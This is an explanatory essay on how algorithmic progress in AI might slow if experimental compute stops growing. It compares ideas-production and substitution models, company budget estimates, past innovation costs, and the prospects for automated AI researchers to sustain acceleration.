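If gains grow with training compute, estimates of past progress are too high for anyone whose budget stays the same. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organization Forethought, estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if budgets grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold at a constant budget of 10¹⁸ operations. At the constant budget, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch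 to the Transformer, so progress after that switch was much slower.

These figures rest on an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, the Transformer's gain at 2017 budgets was 91, compared with 77 in the current one. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, the earlier version also extrapolated further, to 2 × 10²³ operations, and attributed 91% of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes. The larger budget probably explains much of the difference between 21,400 and 3,360, because the gains from both changes keep growing with compute.

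Forethought argues that scale-dependence can move a forecast in either direction. It implies that past progress at a fixed budget was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress will be slower too. But past progress is a weaker guide if each level of compute makes a different set of improvements worthwhile. There might be few good ideas left to find at a budget of 10²⁷ operations, or many more than there ever were at 10¹⁸.

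Measurements support the downward revision, although they come from small networks. The upward revision depends on improvements that nobody has found yet. A researcher in 1990 would have been right to revise upward, since most of the gains from convolutional networks and LSTMs were still to come, but achieving those gains required larger computers.

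## What happens to discovery when experimental compute stops growing?

Estimates of how much a method gains at a given budget leave out the experiments, many of them failed, that were needed to find it. Experimental compute probably rose throughout the neural-network winter, so we have to rely on economic models of research, rather than direct evidence, for what happens when it stops growing. These models give different answers, mainly because they differ on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

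### Ideas that get harder to find

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard model of how research produces ideas, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of algorithms, meaning the factor by which current methods multiply the value of training compute. E is experimental compute, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra compute speeds up research. With λ = 0.5, for example, four times the compute only doubles the pace. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

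g = k · E^λ / A^β

More compute raises this rate, and past progress lowers it. The rate is constant when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λ · g_E = β · g, where g_E is the growth rate of compute. The steady state is therefore

g = (λ/β) · g_E

If algorithms improve faster than this rate, A^β grows faster than E^λ and progress slows, while if they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. Algorithms can keep improving at a constant percentage rate only if experimental compute also keeps growing at a constant percentage rate.

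The arithmetic is simplest if λ = β = 1, so that A grows exactly as fast as E. The ratio is then 1, close to the estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI that Whitfill and his co-authors quote in an appendix. If experimental compute doubles every 20 months, roughly the pace of training compute before 2010, algorithms become eight times as good in five years. If it doubles every six months, they become about 1,000 times as good.

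### The same model with compute held fixed

Now suppose that E stops growing at a moment when algorithms are improving at the rate g₀. From then on A^β rises by the same amount every year, so

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)  and  g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

Algorithms never stop improving, and there is no ceiling on A. But the growth rate falls towards zero. With β = 1, A rises along a straight line instead of an exponential curve:

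| Years after the stop | Doubling every 20 months, continued | The same, then fixed | Doubling every 6 months, continued | The same, then fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3.1 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 64 | 5.2 | about 1 million | 14.9 |
| 20 | 4,096 | 9.3 | about 1 trillion | 28.7 |

Once experimental compute stops growing, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before. If A had been doubling every 20 months, the next doubling takes 29 months and the one after that takes 58. If A had been doubling every six months, those doublings take about 9 and 17 months. The faster field still makes more progress after the stop, but it falls much further behind its earlier trend. After five years, it is below that trend by a factor of about 130, compared with 2.6 for the slower field.

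While compute grows steadily, the exponents matter only through their ratio, λ/β, but once compute stops growing, β also matters on its own. If both exponents were 0.5 instead of 1, the years of growth would look the same, but the improvement ten years after the stop would be 9.5-fold instead of 5.2-fold in the slow case and 63-fold instead of 15-fold in the fast one. Even a perfect record of steady growth is therefore not enough to determine how quickly progress fades afterwards.

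### A forecast of delays

Whitfill and his co-authors used the model to forecast the time horizon of AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The forecast assumes that the horizon depends on A multiplied by training compute. Because horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons.

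A partial check compared large and small models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly in method. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but levelled off somewhat at the high end.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections for future compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens in the years of slower compute growth. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

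These delays combine the effects of smaller training runs and slower discovery. They also depend on Whitfill and colleagues' stated assumption that experimental compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or automated, add nothing. In an appendix, they relax this assumption and give human researchers about two-thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the forecast hardly changes. But they still assume that staff numbers keep growing as before, and they leave out AI systems that do research.

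In the model, an algorithmic gain is also equally useful for training runs of every size. If the gain grows with the size of the run, as it seems to have done for the Transformer, a compute freeze does more harm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

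### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal shares for both inputs it is

Y = [ ½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace of research, each measured against today's level. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(K·L), and enough labour can produce any pace. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to nothing as labour grows, which leaves only the compute term, so with K = 1 the pace can't exceed

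(½)^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2 that is 2⁵, or 32. Unlimited researchers would make progress 32 times as fast as today and no faster.

| Research labour, today = 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The three columns barely differ at ten times the labour, which is about as far as most real data could reach.

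A one-off boost doesn't stop discovery from slowing when compute is fixed, because ideas still get harder to find. Suppose unlimited researchers arrive on the day compute stops growing, and the pace of discovery jumps to its ceiling of 32 times the previous rate. If compute had been doubling every 20 months, the 1990s pace, then with λ = β = 1 algorithms would improve 134-fold in ten years, more than the 64-fold that continued growth in compute would have produced. If compute had been doubling every six months, the pace since 2010, they would improve 445-fold, far short of the million-fold that continued growth would have produced.

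In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also thinks people can extrapolate from small experiments, disputes how low the ceiling is. Economic estimates of ρ from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover adding workers but not making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, industries also tend to reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers could do this by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and running smaller ones.

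The learning curves at Bell Labs and Hochreiter's analysis of vanishing gradients are both cases where thinking saved computing power. But each was a one-time saving, and the argument holds only if researchers keep finding more of them.

Davidson also points out that better algorithms let the same machines run more experiments at a given level of performance. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, yet progress didn't slow. That is a good reply to the sceptic, but the extra experiments don't remove the decay in the ideas-production model. Better algorithms gave past researchers more experiments too, so any β estimated from past progress already includes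 this effect.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. The estimate is a judgement, and he calls the whole analysis tentative.

### When better algorithms supply the researchers

AI systems that do research change the model because they run on the algorithms they improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Suppose these researchers can fully replace both people and experiments. Research input then grows in proportion to A, even though the number of chips is fixed:

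dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · A^λ  so  g ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. With β = 1, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms would have these effects:

| What limits research | λ/β | Growth rate afterwards, start = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute, held fixed | any | 1% |
| Automated researchers | 0.95 | 79% |
| Automated researchers | 1.07 | 138% |

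The last two rows differ by less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. The figure of 1.07 comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and his co-authors get about 1 by dividing the roughly threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency by a similar growth in research inputs.

Tadepalli adds that the share of research tasks AI can perform must also rise quickly enough, because many copies of a weak system can't do work that none of them is capable of. Otherwise, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If that share rises but efficiency doesn't, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, with less compute for each. In his simulations with chips and human labour fixed, progress accelerated and kept accelerating in 49% of cases. Efficiency usually limited progress more than the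 share of tasks did, and its growth rate was the largest source of uncertainty. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out experimental compute, so the 49% is not a forecast for a world short of experiments. Whitfill and his co-authors do the reverse, modelling only experimental compute. Because each model leaves out the other's bottleneck, their results can't show which bottleneck is real.

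### Conflicting estimates from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the substitution directly. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by shifting strongly towards compute, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ):

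change in log(compute per employee) = σ · change in log(wage / price of compute)

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is above 1, adding labour can raise research output without limit even when compute is fixed. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute is associated with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee.

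They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper. With this change, the estimate became −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers would add nothing without additional experiments.

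The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in the model that depends on that number. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and his co-authors cite, is that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

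Even the estimate of 2.58, which favors substitution, depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the first model gave 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 restores the ceiling, which at 0.89 is around 300 times today's pace if the shares are equal. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

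### What past innovations cost, and what their failures cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two large open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute that the original papers reported using. All the experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper, for instance, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics processors.

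About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. Nine needed almost no training, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked with a short test. Some of these nine still need many processors at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing training among processors, used negligible arithmetic but a large cluster.

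Barnett concludes that a cap on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap would also use their compute more carefully than the researchers behind these innovations did. But the half of the innovations that fit under a cap may account for much less than half of the gain. Among innovations that needed real training, reported compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continued, a fixed budget that covers half of this year's innovations would cover fewer in later years. It is unclear whether the newer ideas needed the extra compute or researchers used it because they had it.

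Barnett's totals also omit failed experiments that never reached a paper, and these may be the larger part. The essayist gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that cheap hardware mattered mainly because it made such failures affordable. Supercomputers could have run impressive neural networks years before graphics processors did, he writes, if anyone had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques took many failed prototypes, and nobody would pay to run them on a supercomputer without a success to point to. Researchers with almost no funding could go through "countless iterations of failure" only once the hardware became cheap enough for them.

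Suppose that one idea in a hundred works and each trial takes three weeks. Trying all hundred takes almost six years on one machine. On a machine 32 times as fast, a speedup that took about eight years in the 1990s, it takes a little over two months. The successful trial needs the same number of operations on either machine, so a count like Barnett's would show no difference.

The argument fits much of the record, including Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network, in which he avoided most of the failures because he had hindsight. But trials that needed little compute weren't always sufficient. The fault in the usual starting weights went unnoticed for years, although experiments on a workstation could have revealed it.

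gwern goes further and claims that no alternate history could have produced deep learning decades earlier. He offers no count of failed trials to support this, and one can't test it on the single history available. The author of a forum post, Andrej, in *Nature of progress in deep learning*, is more cautious. He found it hard to name any single thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, apart from supporting organizations that steadily improve shared software and hardware.

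### Why 1990 to 2010 can't calibrate the models

The parameters λ, β and ρ are hard to estimate from these twenty years of research on small machines, because computing power grew throughout and the number of people in machine learning probably did too. When both inputs rise together, very different models can fit the same history.

In an invented example, compute doubles every 20 months, researchers every 60 months and the level of algorithms every 40 months. A model in which only compute matters fits perfectly with λ/β = 0.5. A model that gives researchers two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third fits just as well with λ/β = 0.9, because

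0.9 · ( ⅓ · 1/20 + ⅔ · 1/60 ) = 1/40

If compute then stops growing while the number of researchers continues to grow, progress fades towards zero in the first model and settles at a doubling every 100 months in the second. Data from the twenty years before the stop would give no reason to prefer either model.

Nobody has a figure for algorithmic progress in neural networks between 1990 and 2010. MNIST results come closest, but they cover only handwritten digits, and by 2010 the best ones were too close to tell apart. Early LSTMs were tested on artificial sequences, and language models were tested on texts that changed from paper to paper. Gwern can't remember any graph of neural network performance from those years that could have shown him the trend.

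Progress is also hard to date, because methods such as the LSTM came into wide use long after they were published. If A jumps when a method is published, progress was fast in the 1990s. If it jumps when the method starts to save compute on real tasks, much of the winter's progress belongs to the 2010s, when far more compute was available. The ideas-production model doesn't include this delay between publication and use.

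Many ideas also came from outside neural network research. The maximum margin grew out of statistical learning theory, and Fukushima's Neocognitron drew on studies of the visual cortex in animals. Neither depended much on the field's experimental compute, so a model that attributes all progress to E would overestimate λ. Ideas like these would presumably keep arriving if compute stopped growing, at least until researchers had used up the useful ideas in neighbouring fields.

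The history still rules out some extreme versions of the models. Researchers found useful methods by analysis, so thought can replace some experiments. It doesn't replace all of them, because researchers also left questions open when the runs needed to answer them took too long. Most values of ρ between those extremes are compatible with both facts.

### A slowdown from today's level

If experimental compute stopped growing today, researchers would start with far more of it than they had between 1990 and 2010. Barnett mentions 10²¹ operations a month as one example of a cap, which is enough to run all the experiments in the Transformer paper 25 times each month. Those experiments used about 200,000 times the compute of a typical notable training run in 2010. Researchers could still test many old ideas that nobody could test at scale when they were first proposed.

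In the ideas-production model, however, a high level of compute gives no lasting protection, because researchers have already used it to find the ideas it makes easy. The effect of a stop depends instead on how much growth is lost. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. The fast column of the table is therefore closer to the present than the slow one, and a complete stop now would be a sharper break than a stop in 1995 would have been.

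The effect also depends on what stops growing. If only the size of training runs were limited, experimental compute could still grow, but researchers couldn't test their ideas at larger sizes. If the total stock of chips were fixed, laboratories could shift compute from training to experiments. But if experiments already used 90% of the combined compute, as Epoch AI estimates they did at OpenAI in 2024, shifting the rest would give a one-time increase of only 11% in experimental compute.

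Far more people work on neural networks now than between 1990 and 2010. Staff at leading AI companies grew roughly two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Whether hiring would continue if compute stopped growing depends on the cause. If investors withdrew, companies would probably buy fewer chips and hire fewer people. If regulation or a shortage of electricity limited the number of chips, companies might hire more people to get the most out of the chips they had.

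The largest difference from the 1990s is that AI systems do part of the research. The evidence for how much comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Cunningham and his co-authors cite these self-reported figures from 2026:

| Company | Self-reported figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimate that its model Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
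| Anthropic | Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on running internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months |

The fourfold estimate counts lines of code rather than discoveries, and Cunningham and his co-authors think it is very likely too high. They use it as a generous upper figure to ask whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By their rough calibration, that would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The fourfold gain came with an improvement of about 16 points, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% per point.

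On these figures, if compute stopped growing, AI assistance would reduce the resulting slowdown but not prevent it. That could change, because the return per point seems to be rising and the threshold depends on uncertain estimates.

Automated researchers also run on chips, which human researchers don't. Hochreiter could work on his analysis in 1991 without taking up workstation time. If the total number of chips stopped growing, every chip that ran an automated researcher would be unavailable for experiments, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that laboratories are already making this trade-off on a growing scale.
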